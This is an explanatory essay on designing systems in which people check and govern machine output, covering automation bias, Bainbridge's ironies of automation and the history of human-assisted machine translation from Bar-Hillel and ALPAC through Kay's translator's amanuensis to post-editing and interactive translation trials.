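# Designing AI systems whose output people check and govern

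## What it means to keep a person in the loop

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must act or give approval before the machine's output takes effect. A loan officer who signs off a computer's recommendation works in such a system, and so does a translator who corrects a machine's draft before it goes to the printer. The linguist Martin Kay planned a translator's assistant along these lines in 1980, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

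It is easy to put a person next to a machine, but whether she changes anything depends on details such as what she can see and whether she could still do the job without the machine. One example is a courier who delivers parcels by van, using a navigation app. She knows the town, the app has live traffic data, and on some mornings it shows a route she would not have picked.

### Automation and augmentation

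The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation authority's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. Augmentation uses a machine to extend what a person can do. A self-driving van would automate a courier's driving, while a live map of roadworks augments it by giving her more information as she chooses her route.

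In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) made an early case for augmentation based on a record of his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tracked what he did during the hours he counted as technical thinking. About 85 per cent of that time went on preparing to think, by finding things out, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting six experimental results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. Licklider admitted that observing only himself gave thin evidence, but it suggested a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while machines would do the routine work between decisions.

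Licklider distinguished this partnership from the large computer installations of his day, where engineers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and kept people on to do the rest. He called these systems "semi-automatic" and denied that they were partnerships. He also did not expect the partnership to last forever. He was willing to concede that machines would one day outdo the brain at most things, but he argued that people and machines should work together until then, which might take 10 years or 500. On that view, the case for keeping a person in the loop depends on what she adds, which researchers can measure.

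Two years later, Engelbart (1962) described in *Augmenting Human Intellect* what such work might look like. His imagined architect works at a screen with a computer called the "clerk". The architect starts every step and sees its result at once. When he enters an excavation, a floor slab or some walls, the drawing changes, and he can ask for any view of the building. When he checks for glare, the clerk computes that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect has to decide what to do about it.

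Engelbart wanted to improve the system made up of a trained person and her tools, language and methods. A better tool changes only one part of that system. If a delivery firm gives a courier a better routing app but never shows her how to question a route, her deliveries may not get any faster.

### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system repeatedly takes in information, decides, and acts. Suppose the courier's next van can drive itself. If it waits for her to press a button before each change of route, she is in the loop. If it changes route by itself while she watches and can take the wheel, she is on the loop. Her manager at the depot is over the loop, because he sets the objectives and reviews the monthly figures but doesn't see individual route changes.

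Each position can fail in a different way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists rubber-stamping when there is too much to review as a risk for the person in the loop, and fading vigilance and too many alerts as risks for the person on the loop. The person over the loop finds out about problems late and may miss harm to one individual.

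Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish being in the loop from being on it by what causes the output. A person is in the loop if the process yields no output without her. She is on the loop if the process yields output by default and she can prevent, modify or override it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this distinction and concludes that, contrary to ordinary usage, oversight in the strict sense is done from on the loop, because an overseer stands outside the process she oversees. Baum and Laux hold that even if a courier watches all day and never touches the wheel, her restraint still matters, since she would have stopped a bad turn. This is true only if she would have noticed the turn.

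Most people use "human in the loop" loosely. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, applies the phrase to any system in which people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces this looseness to three separate histories. In aviation, the person in the loop prevents accidents; in the debate over autonomous weapons, they authorise the consequential act; and in machine learning, they supply feedback that engineers use to train the next model.

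Systems also differ in who runs the process. In the courier's present van, she drives and the app advises. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) would call this "AI-in-the-loop", and argues that many systems presented as human-in-the-loop are really this kind. The distinction matters for design because an advisory system does harm when the person misreads it or relies on it too much, whereas a machine that runs the process can do harm directly.

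### Stages and levels

A person may be in the loop for one of a system's tasks and on the loop for another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

| Stage | The courier does it | The machine does it |
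|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | She listens to the traffic news | The app collects speeds from other vehicles |
| Analysing it | She reckons how long each road will take | The app predicts the times |
| Deciding | She picks a road | The app picks one |
| Acting | She steers | The van steers |

Splitting the work this way shows that a system can automate more without reducing a person's control. An app that automates only the first two rows leaves the courier every choice she had before. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the level of automation at each stage mainly by its effect on how well people perform, and then by how reliable the machine is and how serious a mistake would be. They reasoned that automation changes what people do and can give them new work in coordinating with the machine.

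There are many possible settings between manual and automatic, and the 2000 model names ten. Two of the higher ones look very similar. A report on automation in aviation by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes one mode in which the system decides and acts once the person agrees, and another in which it acts unless the person vetoes it. If the courier does nothing, the van waits for her in the first mode but turns in the second. If she was looking at her parcel list when it turned, nobody checked the turn.

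### Human-centred design

Designers can use human-centred design to find out which setting will suit a particular group of people, since no scale can determine this. They study the users at work, build a prototype, test it with them, revise it, and repeat. A team designing for couriers would begin by riding in the vans. They might learn that drivers rarely get lost and mostly lose time looking for somewhere to stop. They would then mock up a screen that shows loading bays and have a few couriers try it on real rounds. If they found that nobody reads a written warning at a junction, the next version would use a sound instead.

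Licklider and Engelbart both did something similar. Licklider used a diary to study one user, himself. Engelbart recommended building a prototype for computer programmers first, taking the quickest gains, and using those to pursue the next ones. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, extends the idea by arguing that people should help set a system's requirements and take part in its deployment and governance, as well as its daily operation.

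Tests with users can miss serious problems, though, because the tests are usually short and mostly take place on ordinary days. Some of the worst problems appear only after a machine has worked well for a long time.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of those problems is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants, with examples from the flight deck. It describes a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these are watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

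Taking over from an automated system takes skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots one way and then the other. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. She also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. And she lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

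Monitoring works no better. Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. More fundamentally, if the firm installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, she has no clear grounds for rejecting its decisions, and Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task".

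A courier might follow her navigation screen for two years and stop learning the back streets. If a bridge then closes and the signal drops, she will have a van full of parcels and won't know the streets well enough to find another route.

This challenges Licklider, who listed very rare situations among the things people should handle. He had good reason to, since each rare event is unlikely but there are so many kinds that together they are too likely to ignore. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) also argues that designers' procedures and automation work only because of the human variability they try to eliminate. Bainbridge's argument doesn't contradict this, but adds that people need practice to keep their ability to improvise. Licklider's partner, unlike someone who only waits for emergencies, gets that practice by framing problems and judging results all day.

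Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* later tested part of her claim in an experiment. Thirty people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. While it worked, they did best when the machine carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Simulation trials cannot show the effects of years of disuse, so evidence of deskilling (the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it) has to come from working life. Some of that evidence now comes from medicine.

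Bainbridge's remedies add expense or reduce efficiency. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Machines should fail obviously. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even where a faster method exists. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most operator training.

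Some of this doesn't apply to slower work, since a translator can reread a doubtful sentence, while a plant operator may have only seconds. But people doing slower work also lose practice, and they too have trouble judging a machine that is usually right. The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that keeping a human in the loop is today's default, and they widely expected a move to having a human on the loop. One of them spoke of gradually releasing the human as confidence in the system grows. A long run without failures is a reasonable ground for confidence, but according to Bainbridge, people also stop watching well during such a run.

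### When to accept the machine's answer

Researchers call part of this problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. The courier does the first when she follows the screen into a flooded lane, and the second when she drives past a "road closed" sign because the screen shows a clear road. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

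If that goes well enough, the pair can reach complementarity, which means that person and machine together do better than either alone. The hope goes back to Licklider's remark that people and computers are good at different things, but the standard is hard to meet. Suppose that over 100 mornings the app picks the best route on 80 and the courier alone would pick it on 70. On 60 mornings both are right, on 20 only the app, on 10 only the courier, and on the last 10 neither. The van takes the best route 80 times if she always follows the app, and would take it 90 times if she always knew which of the two to believe. If the pair scores 77, they do better than the courier alone but worse than the app alone, so they fall short of complementarity and the firm would do better if she always followed the app.

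Each time she overrides the app, she gains a morning if it is one of the 10 she has right and loses one if it is one of the 20 the app has right. Overriding at random when they disagree therefore makes things worse. She needs some sign of whether she or the app is right that morning.

A confidence figure on the screen could be that sign if it is well calibrated, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the routes the app marks as 90 per cent sure, nine in ten should turn out best. Calibration alone is not enough, because an app that put 80 per cent beside every route would be perfectly calibrated over those 100 mornings but would not help the courier tell which route to doubt.

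### Six questions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. For example, a radiologist notices that the machine's reading is wrong, judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report. If she fails at any step, the earlier steps are wasted. Six questions help identify where a given system fails to support the person checking it.

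1. Who starts the work? A courier who has a road in mind before she opens the app has something to compare the screen with.
2. What can the checker see? A blue line on a map gives her an answer. The closed bridge that the line avoids gives her a reason.
3. Where does the design draw attention? An app that beeps at every junction will not get her to look up at the one that matters.
4. When can the person intervene? She may get her chance before the turn, halfway through it, or only when the manager reads the month's figures.
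5. What happens to a correction? When she reports a closed road, her report may fix that one trip, update the map for every driver, or disappear.
6. Who has the power to stop the system, and who answers for the result? These can be different people. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a reviewer's approval does not move accountability away from the organisation that deployed the machine. They borrow Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person whose place in the chain is to absorb the blame for a failure that she had neither the authority nor the information to prevent.

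## Martin Kay's 1980 plan for a translator's assistant

Translation was among the first jobs that researchers tried to automate completely and then had to bring people back into. The American government funded machine translation research for about a decade, but had largely stopped by 1980. Kay (1980), in *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation*, argued that the researchers had automated the part of the job they understood least. He proposed a machine that would start with the translator's typing and look-ups, and move towards translation itself only as fast as she learned to trust it.

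### Bar-Hillel and ALPAC

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel believed that in June 1952 he was the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on machine translation. Bar-Hillel (1953) soon argued that researchers would have to give up either high accuracy or full automation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spent three million dollars a year, and many of those workers still wanted both. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, called their goal "fully automatic, high quality translation", meaning work as good as an experienced translator's with nobody correcting it. He thought this was unattainable, even in the long term.

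Bar-Hillel's best-known argument is about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it in the pen. Every reader takes this to be a playpen, because a toy box will not fit inside a writing pen. The computers of the day did not have this knowledge of sizes. When colleagues suggested supplying it, he replied in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) that the machine would need a universal encyclopaedia and the ability to draw endless inferences from it, such as that a room holding eight chairs holds more than five. He conceded that he had no idea how often such sentences came up, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they came up sometimes, anyone who promised human quality would have to employ a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's translation.

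Many groups aimed to give the post-editor a smooth text that would be right about 95 per cent of the time. For instance, the program might print a word's most frequent translation wherever it could not determine the word's meaning. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous because smooth, grammatical sentences give a reader few clues that anything is wrong. He wanted the program to print several translations where the right one was uncertain, and a single clean sentence only when that sentence was about as reliable as a qualified translator's.

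In 1964 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) began to review machine translation research for the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had been funding it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) recommended supporting human translators, with machine aids where useful. The committee found no shortage of translators into English. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Kay, who was thinking of all the world's languages, later started from the opposite premise, that the world badly needed translators.

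ALPAC's evidence on post-editing was discouraging. *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the National Academies' ALPAC report, describes how Georgetown University's project had to fall back on post-editing when it tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work. The post-edited translation took slightly longer to produce than an ordinary one and cost more. Readers of physics texts scored 13 per cent lower on comprehension with post-edited output from the Air Force's system than with human translations, and 29 per cent lower with the raw output.

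The National Academies' *Translation Versus Postediting of Machine Translation*, an appendix to the committee's report, gives the results of a small trial. Twenty-three translators each translated one passage from a Russian book on cybernetics and post-edited a machine version of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks, but the four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they post-edited, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. Some of that convergence is expected, because these were extreme scores on one short passage. But the range of speeds across the whole group also narrowed, from between 4.2 and 19.5 words a minute in translating to between 3.9 and 12.7 in post-editing.

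Eight of the 23 said they almost had to translate the original to correct the machine's version, and only one seldom looked at the original. Some complained that the machine offered too many alternatives for a word. Their complaint counts against Bar-Hillel's advice, although he had warned that a post-editor could handle only so many. One system of the period printed "on/in/at/to" for a single Russian preposition.

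In *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages*, Kay cited a similar result from an informal comparison in 1971. Translators working by hand managed about 450 words an hour, and editors correcting the output of SYSTRAN, a newer system, about 400. The comparison used a single short paper, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with ALPAC's figures.

### The cost of checking

In his 1980 paper, Kay explained why correcting a machine's translation could take so long. His example was the French pronoun *il*, which may have to become "it" or "he". Choosing between them requires knowing what the pronoun refers to. Defenders of machine translation said that a program need not solve every such case if it got most of them right. Kay answered that a program that is right most of the time is of very little use unless something indicates when it is wrong.

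Suppose a program translates 90 per cent of pronouns correctly. If nobody can tell which 10 per cent are wrong, someone has to check all of them. Finding a pronoun and working out whether it is right takes much longer than typing the correction. Kay concluded that it hardly matters whether the program is right 99, 90 or 50 per cent of the time, because the checker's work is much the same.

Suppose a text contains 1,000 pronouns. Each takes 10 seconds to check, and each wrong one takes another 5 seconds to correct.

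| Situation | Pronouns checked | Errors corrected | Seconds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent right, no flag | 1,000 | 500 | 12,500 | 0 |
| 90 per cent right, no flag | 1,000 | 100 | 10,500 | 0 |
| 90 per cent right, flag marks 150 and catches all 100 errors | 150 | 100 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Same, but the flag misses 20 errors | 150 | 80 | 1,900 | 20 |
| Same, and the translator checks the other 850 too | 1,000 | 100 | 10,500 | 0 |

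Raising the machine's accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent removes four-fifths of the errors but only 16 per cent of the work. Flagging every doubtful pronoun then removes 81 per cent of the remaining work, without improving any pronoun's translation. Kay acknowledged that a program that could point a proofreader to every doubtful pronoun would clearly be useful.

The table also shows how much depends on the flag catching every error. When it misses 20, the translator finishes 100 seconds sooner because she has fewer corrections to make, but she hands over a text with 20 wrong pronouns and can't see from her screen that they are there. If her client needs every pronoun right, she also has to check the 850 unmarked ones, and her total time is exactly the same as with no flag. If the client accepts 2 per cent wrong, she can stop at 1,900 seconds. But she can make that choice only if somebody has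 measured how many errors the flag usually misses.

Pronouns are only one kind of decision, and a single sentence requires many. If a stretch of text requires seven decisions and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult passages, so more of the other passages are free of errors, but the checker still does not know which ones.

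### The translator's amanuensis

Kay called his alternative "the translator's amanuensis", after the word for a secretary who takes dictation. He had not built it, and he invented its details to illustrate an approach in which the machine takes over only what it can already do reliably.

The amanuensis starts out as a word processor with two windows, the upper one showing the original text. In the workflow Kay describes, the translator copies the whole original into the lower window, then replaces the copy piece by piece until little or none of it is left. This lets the machine record which words in the translation correspond to which words in the original.

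The next addition is a dictionary. The translator points at a word, say *spécificateur*, and a small window opens with a brief summary of the entry. Symbols in the summary stand for further detail on syntax or meaning, and she opens only what she needs. If she looks the word up again later, the window shows the part of the entry she had reached. She can also edit the dictionary, adding a note for this document or making a lasting change for other translators. The program also keeps a temporary list of words that are unusually frequent in the text and phrases that recur. By reading the list before she starts, she can spot likely problems and settle some of them in advance.

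The translator can put word choices she has not settled in special brackets, which show on the screen but not in the printed translation. If she cannot yet tell whether *spécificateur* should be "specifier" or "determiner", she types one of them inside the brackets. When the term comes up again, a copy of the bracketed word goes into the new place and stays linked to the old one. If she later changes one copy, the rest change too, with endings such as plurals adjusted to fit. She can also keep both candidates in the brackets and switch between them by pointing at a number. An ordinary search-and-replace command would change every "specifier" in the text, including any she had used for another French word.

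Kay brings in machine translation only after all this, as a command the translator applies to a selected passage. If she doesn't want to be involved in the process, the program displays a draft in the lower window and she corrects it as post-editors always had. Otherwise, she tells the program which kinds of decision to ask her about, such as what a pronoun refers to, and it stops at each one and displays a question.

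Kay had helped develop the idea behind an earlier program that asked such questions, the Rand Corporation's MIND system. A 1971 version analysed each sentence and passed anything it could not resolve to a human consultant, for example by listing what a pronoun might refer to. Because the questions were all about understanding the original, Kay suggested in his account of MIND that the consultant might need to know only the original language and the subject. He described preliminary experiments in translating technical manuals from English into Korean as encouraging, but gave no figures.

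A translator would soon tire of a program that asked about every ambiguity, and many ambiguities make no difference to the translation. In "The man looked at the girl with the telescope," either person could have the telescope. A word-for-word French version has the same ambiguity, so the program doesn't need to ask. But in "The man looked at the girl with penetrating eyes," the French wording depends on whose eyes they are. A program can tell these cases apart only by doing the analysis that asking the translator was meant to avoid.

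Kay suggested that the program follow every reading of a sentence and list the translations each reading allows. If one translation appears on every list, the program can use it without asking the translator anything. In his example, a French sentence about signing a document, *pourvu que* could introduce a condition or, less plausibly, mean that someone has supplied the document, and "provided that" fits both readings. If the lists have no translation in common, the program can work out which few questions would settle the choice. Kay let the translator decide which kinds of question she wanted, and he set no numerical threshold for how doubtful a case must be to justify an interruption.

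### Why the translator should come in early

Kay gave three reasons to expect better results when a translator takes part during the process than when she corrects the finished text. One is that if the program stops wherever its designers had no reliable method, it directs her attention to the places that need it. If it guesses instead, she has to find the guesses among the sentences that came out well.

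He also pointed out that decisions depend on one another. If the program wrongly takes *pourvu* to mean "supplied", it may then look for what came with the document, and any answer it finds will be wrong. A person who answers the question about *pourvu* correctly prevents the later errors.

His remaining reason was that the amanuensis would spare the translator repeated corrections. A post-editor who corrects a term on the first page must expect to correct it many more times. A translator using the amanuensis settles the term at its first occurrence, and the program treats later occurrences the same way. Kay distrusted programs that learned from their own output, because an early mistake could then spread through the whole text. His program would store only decisions the translator had agreed to.

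Kay had no system on which to test these arguments. They assume that the program can recognise its own doubtful cases, and that answering its questions takes less time than making the corrections the answers prevent.

In *Machines and People in Translation*, a 1987 talk, Kay (1989) also wanted programs to phrase their questions as one person naturally would to another, and never to ask again about a technical phrase the translator had already settled. Above all, he warned against leaving professionals "clearing up after an incompetent machine day after day". There were already too few translators, he said, and work like that would drive more of them away.

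### Melby's workstation and translation memory

By then, Alan Melby's group at Brigham Young University had built a system that asked questions early, and translators disliked it. The first version of the group's Interactive Translation System asked questions about every sentence in a text before it displayed a translation of the first one. The translator then had to correct the machine's errors and change nothing else, even where she would rather have translated the sentence from scratch. Melby (1982), in *Multi-Level Translation Aids in a Distributed System*, reported that people found many of the questions uninteresting and often felt more like a "garbage collector" than a translator. They took part early, as Kay wanted, but could not choose the questions or reject the draft.

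Melby cited Kay's insistence on the translator's control and planned a second version with three levels of help. The translator could switch between levels in the middle of a sentence. The lowest would give her a word processor and lists of terms, which she could use even if the original was on paper. If the original was on the computer, the next level would offer dictionary translations of the terms in the current passage, and she could insert one with a keystroke or two. The highest level would add machine translations of whole sentences, which the program would grade from A (probable human quality) to D (severely deficient). She could ask to see only those above a certain grade, and would never have to use any of them.

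Melby's grades are an early form of quality estimation, the automatic prediction of how good a translation is, or where it is wrong, without a reference translation. His group was still programming the system, so he had no results for it. He pointed to a Canadian program called METEO, which translated weather forecasts and accepted about 80 per cent of its own sentences. Those went out without post-editing, and people translated the rest without seeing the machine's attempts. METEO is a working example of the exception Kay allowed for, a program with an automatic way of deciding when its output can be trusted. But weather forecasts are an unusually narrow kind of text, and Melby did not say how many errors the accepted sentences contained.

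Another line of work gave translators something like the memory Kay wanted. Peter Arthern headed English translation at the secretariat of the Council of the European Communities, where documents often quoted whole passages from older ones without naming the source. Translators lost time hunting for the earlier version or translating the passage again. Arthern (1979), in *Machine Translation and Computerized Terminology Systems*, proposed storing every text with its translations. For each sentence of a new document, the computer would find the nearest stored sentence and print its translation. The translator would change names and dates, join up the passages and translate whatever was new, and her finished version would also go into the store.

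Translators now call this translation memory, and it has no single inventor. Krollmann (1971) had already used ALPAC's recommendations to plan a data bank for technical translators. In *The origins of the translator's workstation*, Hutchins (1998) traced the workstation's tools to proposals from the 1970s and early 1980s, many of them made independently. According to *Long term memories*, a history of the technique, the first commercial version was probably the Translation Support System from ALPS, a company in the same Utah town as Melby's university. Hutchins (1999) wrote that such aids really emerged in the early 1990s, when firms such as Trados sold complete workstations.

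A translation memory makes checking easier because a person has already worked on the stored translation, and the program can show how the new sentence differs from the old one. If only a date has changed, the translator knows where to look. She still needs to read the sentence in its new context, because "it" may refer to something else and need a different pronoun in the translation. If the stored translation contains a mistake, the program will keep offering it until somebody corrects the stored version.

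A journal reprinted Kay's 1980 paper in 1997 with a short sequel, *It's still the proper place* (Kay, 1997). In the sequel, Kay returned to the question by discussing Verbmobil, a speech translation project that the German research ministry had set up in 1992. As the title indicates, his position had not changed. In *Machine Translation*, a survey published the same year, Kay (1997) wrote that the field had changed remarkably little since the fifties.

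### How the argument has aged

Most of what Kay believed about the limits of computers has turned out to be wrong. He thought it unlikely that anyone could engineer good translation without an adequate science of language. He also dismissed methods based on the statistics of texts as ad hoc fixes, each worth slightly less than the one before. Neural translation systems, which came into wide use from about 2016, and the large language models that followed them learned from enormous quantities of text, without anyone first working out a theory of pronouns. They choose the right pronoun in most ordinary passages. They can also handle Bar-Hillel's example of the toy box in the pen, which he said no imaginable program would manage. Kay wrote that machine translation had no chance of meeting the world's needs, but people now read vast amounts of it unedited.

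Kay also overstated his case about checking. Accuracy hardly matters when correcting an error takes little time compared with checking for it, as with a pronoun, but a bad sentence may need rewriting. Suppose a text has 100 sentences, and a translator takes 20 seconds to compare a machine-translated sentence with the original, another 40 to rewrite a bad one, and 50 to translate one from scratch. Without the machine, she needs 5,000 seconds. With it, she needs 5,200 if it gets 20 sentences right, 4,000 if it gets 50 right, and 2,400 if it gets 90 right. On figures like these, better machines make post-editing worthwhile even though she still reads every sentence. Later trials with professional translators measured how much time it saves.

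The part of Kay's argument that still holds is the 20 seconds needed to check each sentence. At 90 per cent accuracy, checking 100 sentences takes up 2,000 of the 2,400 seconds. Even if the machine got all 100 right, the translator would still spend those 2,000 seconds checking if she had no way of knowing that. Small risks also still multiply. If each decision is 99 per cent reliable, a sentence that requires seven decisions is right 93 per cent of the time, but ten such sentences in a row have only an even chance of containing no error.

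Finding an error may even take longer now than it did in ALPAC's time. ALPAC's post-editors worked on contorted sentences, and some systems of the time left Russian words untranslated in capital letters, so many of the errors were easy to see. A modern system's mistake is more often a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, which is what Bar-Hillel feared from smooth output. It also comes after a long run of good sentences, when Bainbridge expected people to stop watching well. Quality estimation can now highlight doubtful words, but if it misses some errors, the translator still faces the choice in the last two rows of the pronoun table.

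Kay's case for early intervention has to be adapted for neural systems. The programs he knew made a chain of separate decisions, and a designer could have the program pause at one of them for the translator's input. A neural system has no separate step for working out what a pronoun refers to. But it usually produces its output word by word, with each word depending on the ones before, so a translator who corrects an early word can still change what follows. Her correction carries over to the next document only if the designers gave the system somewhere to store it.

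This arithmetic applies only where somebody has to vouch for the whole text. Bar-Hillel accepted that a rougher translation would do in very many situations, and a reader who wants only the gist of an article may not check anything. Arthern's office required complete fidelity to the meaning. He proposed to time the whole job, from the arrival of the original to the typing of an accurate final copy, and to use machine translation only if it clearly reduced the total time.

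## Professional translators correcting and steering machine translation

Researchers have since run many timed trials like those Arthern proposed, with professional translators. They have mostly tested two designs, post-editing and interactive machine translation. In the interactive design, the translator writes the translation, and the program keeps suggesting an ending for the sentence that fits what she has typed so far. Both designs need someone who knows both languages and can compare the translation with the original, so people who cannot read the result need other kinds of help.

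### Post-editing trials after ALPAC

ALPAC's translators had gained no speed on average from post-editing. Organisations such as the European Union and the Pan-American Health Organization adopted it anyway from the 1970s, and it became more common as machine translation improved. *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?* (Koponen, 2016) reviewed the later trials. At the software company Autodesk, 12 professionals produced on average 74 per cent more words an hour when they post-edited than when they translated from scratch, and the company's quality team found more sentences to correct in the translations done from scratch. Two other trials found no significant gain in speed, but one tested trainees and the other people who had never post-edited. The usefulness of the output also depended on the languages. Translators at the European Commission could reuse most of the machine's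 French–Spanish output, but from English into Finnish it gave them ideas for wording at best.

Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, tried to separate the effect of post-editing from differences between translators and between sentences. They hired 16 professionals each for Arabic, French and German. Each person translated the same 27 English sentences from Wikipedia, a random selection from scratch and the rest by correcting Google Translate's version. Raters recruited online then compared the translations in pairs. In all three languages, post-editing took less time and the raters preferred the post-edited translations.

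Six of the 16 German translators were faster on average when they worked from scratch than when they post-edited. When post-editing, translators typed less, paused less often but for longer, and produced translations closer to Google's draft than those written without it. The draft therefore influenced them even though they were free to delete it. The raters did not find the sentences worse for this, but they judged one sentence at a time and the translators could not see the whole document, so the trial could not detect problems such as a term that changes halfway through a text.

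When Green and colleagues asked translators which method was quickest, 69 per cent chose post-editing. The translators did not know where the drafts came from, and one called the drafts far better than Google's.

### How the interactive method works

An interactive program starts by showing a complete translation in grey. The translator can accept the next word, a phrase or the whole sentence with a key, or she can type something else. Whatever she has accepted or typed so far is called the prefix. Each time the prefix changes, the program searches again for the most probable translation that begins with it, and updates the grey text. Green, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, write this search as a formula:

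ê = arg max w · φ(e, f), over all e that begin with h

Here f is the original sentence, h is the prefix and e is any possible translation. φ(e, f) is a list of measurements, such as how well the phrases in e match those in f and how natural e is as a sentence. The weights w set how much each measurement counts towards a single score, and ê is the highest-scoring translation that begins with h. If h is empty, ê is the draft that a post-editor would get. A neural system can do the same by holding the prefix fixed and predicting the words that follow it.

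Suppose the original is *La réunion a été reportée à jeudi*, and the program gives its four best candidates these probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| The meeting was postponed until Thursday. | 0.40 |
| The meeting has been postponed until Thursday. | 0.25 |
| The meeting was moved to Thursday. | 0.10 |
| We have moved the meeting to Thursday. | 0.05 |

The program first suggests "The meeting was postponed until Thursday." The translator accepts the first three words but prefers "moved", so she types an "m". Only the third candidate still fits, and the grey text changes to "moved to Thursday". By typing one letter, she has changed both the verb and its preposition, which is the kind of early intervention Kay wanted.

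A real program has too many candidate translations to list, and it has to search them quickly. Users of the 2014 program found it sluggish unless it responded within about 300 milliseconds. Translators also type names, misspellings and words the program has never seen, and then no candidate begins with what they have typed. Green and colleagues let any word of the original correspond to the unknown word, with a very poor score, so that the program could continue from whatever the translator had typed.

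### From TransType to Lilt

Early interactive systems, such as MIND and the first version of Melby's, asked people questions about the meaning of the source text. TransType, a research project that began in the late 1990s, instead let translators steer by typing the translation. *Human-centered, augmented machine translation* (Briva-Iglesias, 2025) reports that simulations suggested TransType could save up to 66 per cent of keystrokes. But when translators used it, their productivity fell by as much as 35 per cent compared with unaided typing, although they believed they were working faster. Translators have to read every suggestion, including the wrong ones, whereas a simulated user can accept or ignore suggestions instantly.

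A follow-up project, TransType 2, achieved gains of 12.5 to 20 per cent over unaided translation, but did not compare the program with post-editing. The first direct comparison came in 2009, with a program called Caitra. Post-editing was 39 per cent faster, though the participants liked the interactive method more.

Spence Green and others at Stanford began work on their own interactive system, Predictive Translation Memory, in 2011. It showed the grey completion and a menu of up to four phrases where the translator was typing. Shading marked the words of the original she had already covered, and hovering over any word showed its translations. One key inserted the whole completion, which in effect switched her to post-editing. Jeffrey Heer, who worked on the system, later used it as an example in "Agency plus automation", his paper on designing such tools.

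In the 2014 trial, Green and colleagues recruited 16 professionals to translate from French into English and another 16 to translate from English into German. Each translated about 3,000 words of software, medical and news text, part of it by post-editing and part interactively. After three exclusions, the estimated time per sentence was:

| | French to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
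| Post-editing | 46.0 seconds | 51.8 seconds |
| Interactive | 54.6 seconds | 63.3 seconds |

The interactive method was 19 per cent slower than post-editing in one language pair and 22 per cent slower in the other. Professional raters slightly preferred its translations from French to English, where an interactive translation had about a 53 per cent chance of being preferred to a post-edited one. They found no significant difference from English to German. All the translators knew post-editing and none had used the interactive method, so practice may explain part of the gap in speed. Many of them thought they could have matched their post-editing speed with more time.

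The trial also tested what a program can learn from corrections. Green and colleagues adjusted the English–German system to fit the translators' finished work, then measured how much editing its output needed on other sentences. With interactive corrections, the editing needed fell from 44.05 to 42.35 per cent, and with post-edited ones, from 41.05 to 40.34. Almost all of the interactive gain depended on the program's log of which words in the translation matched which words in the original; without it, the figure fell only to 43.99 per cent.

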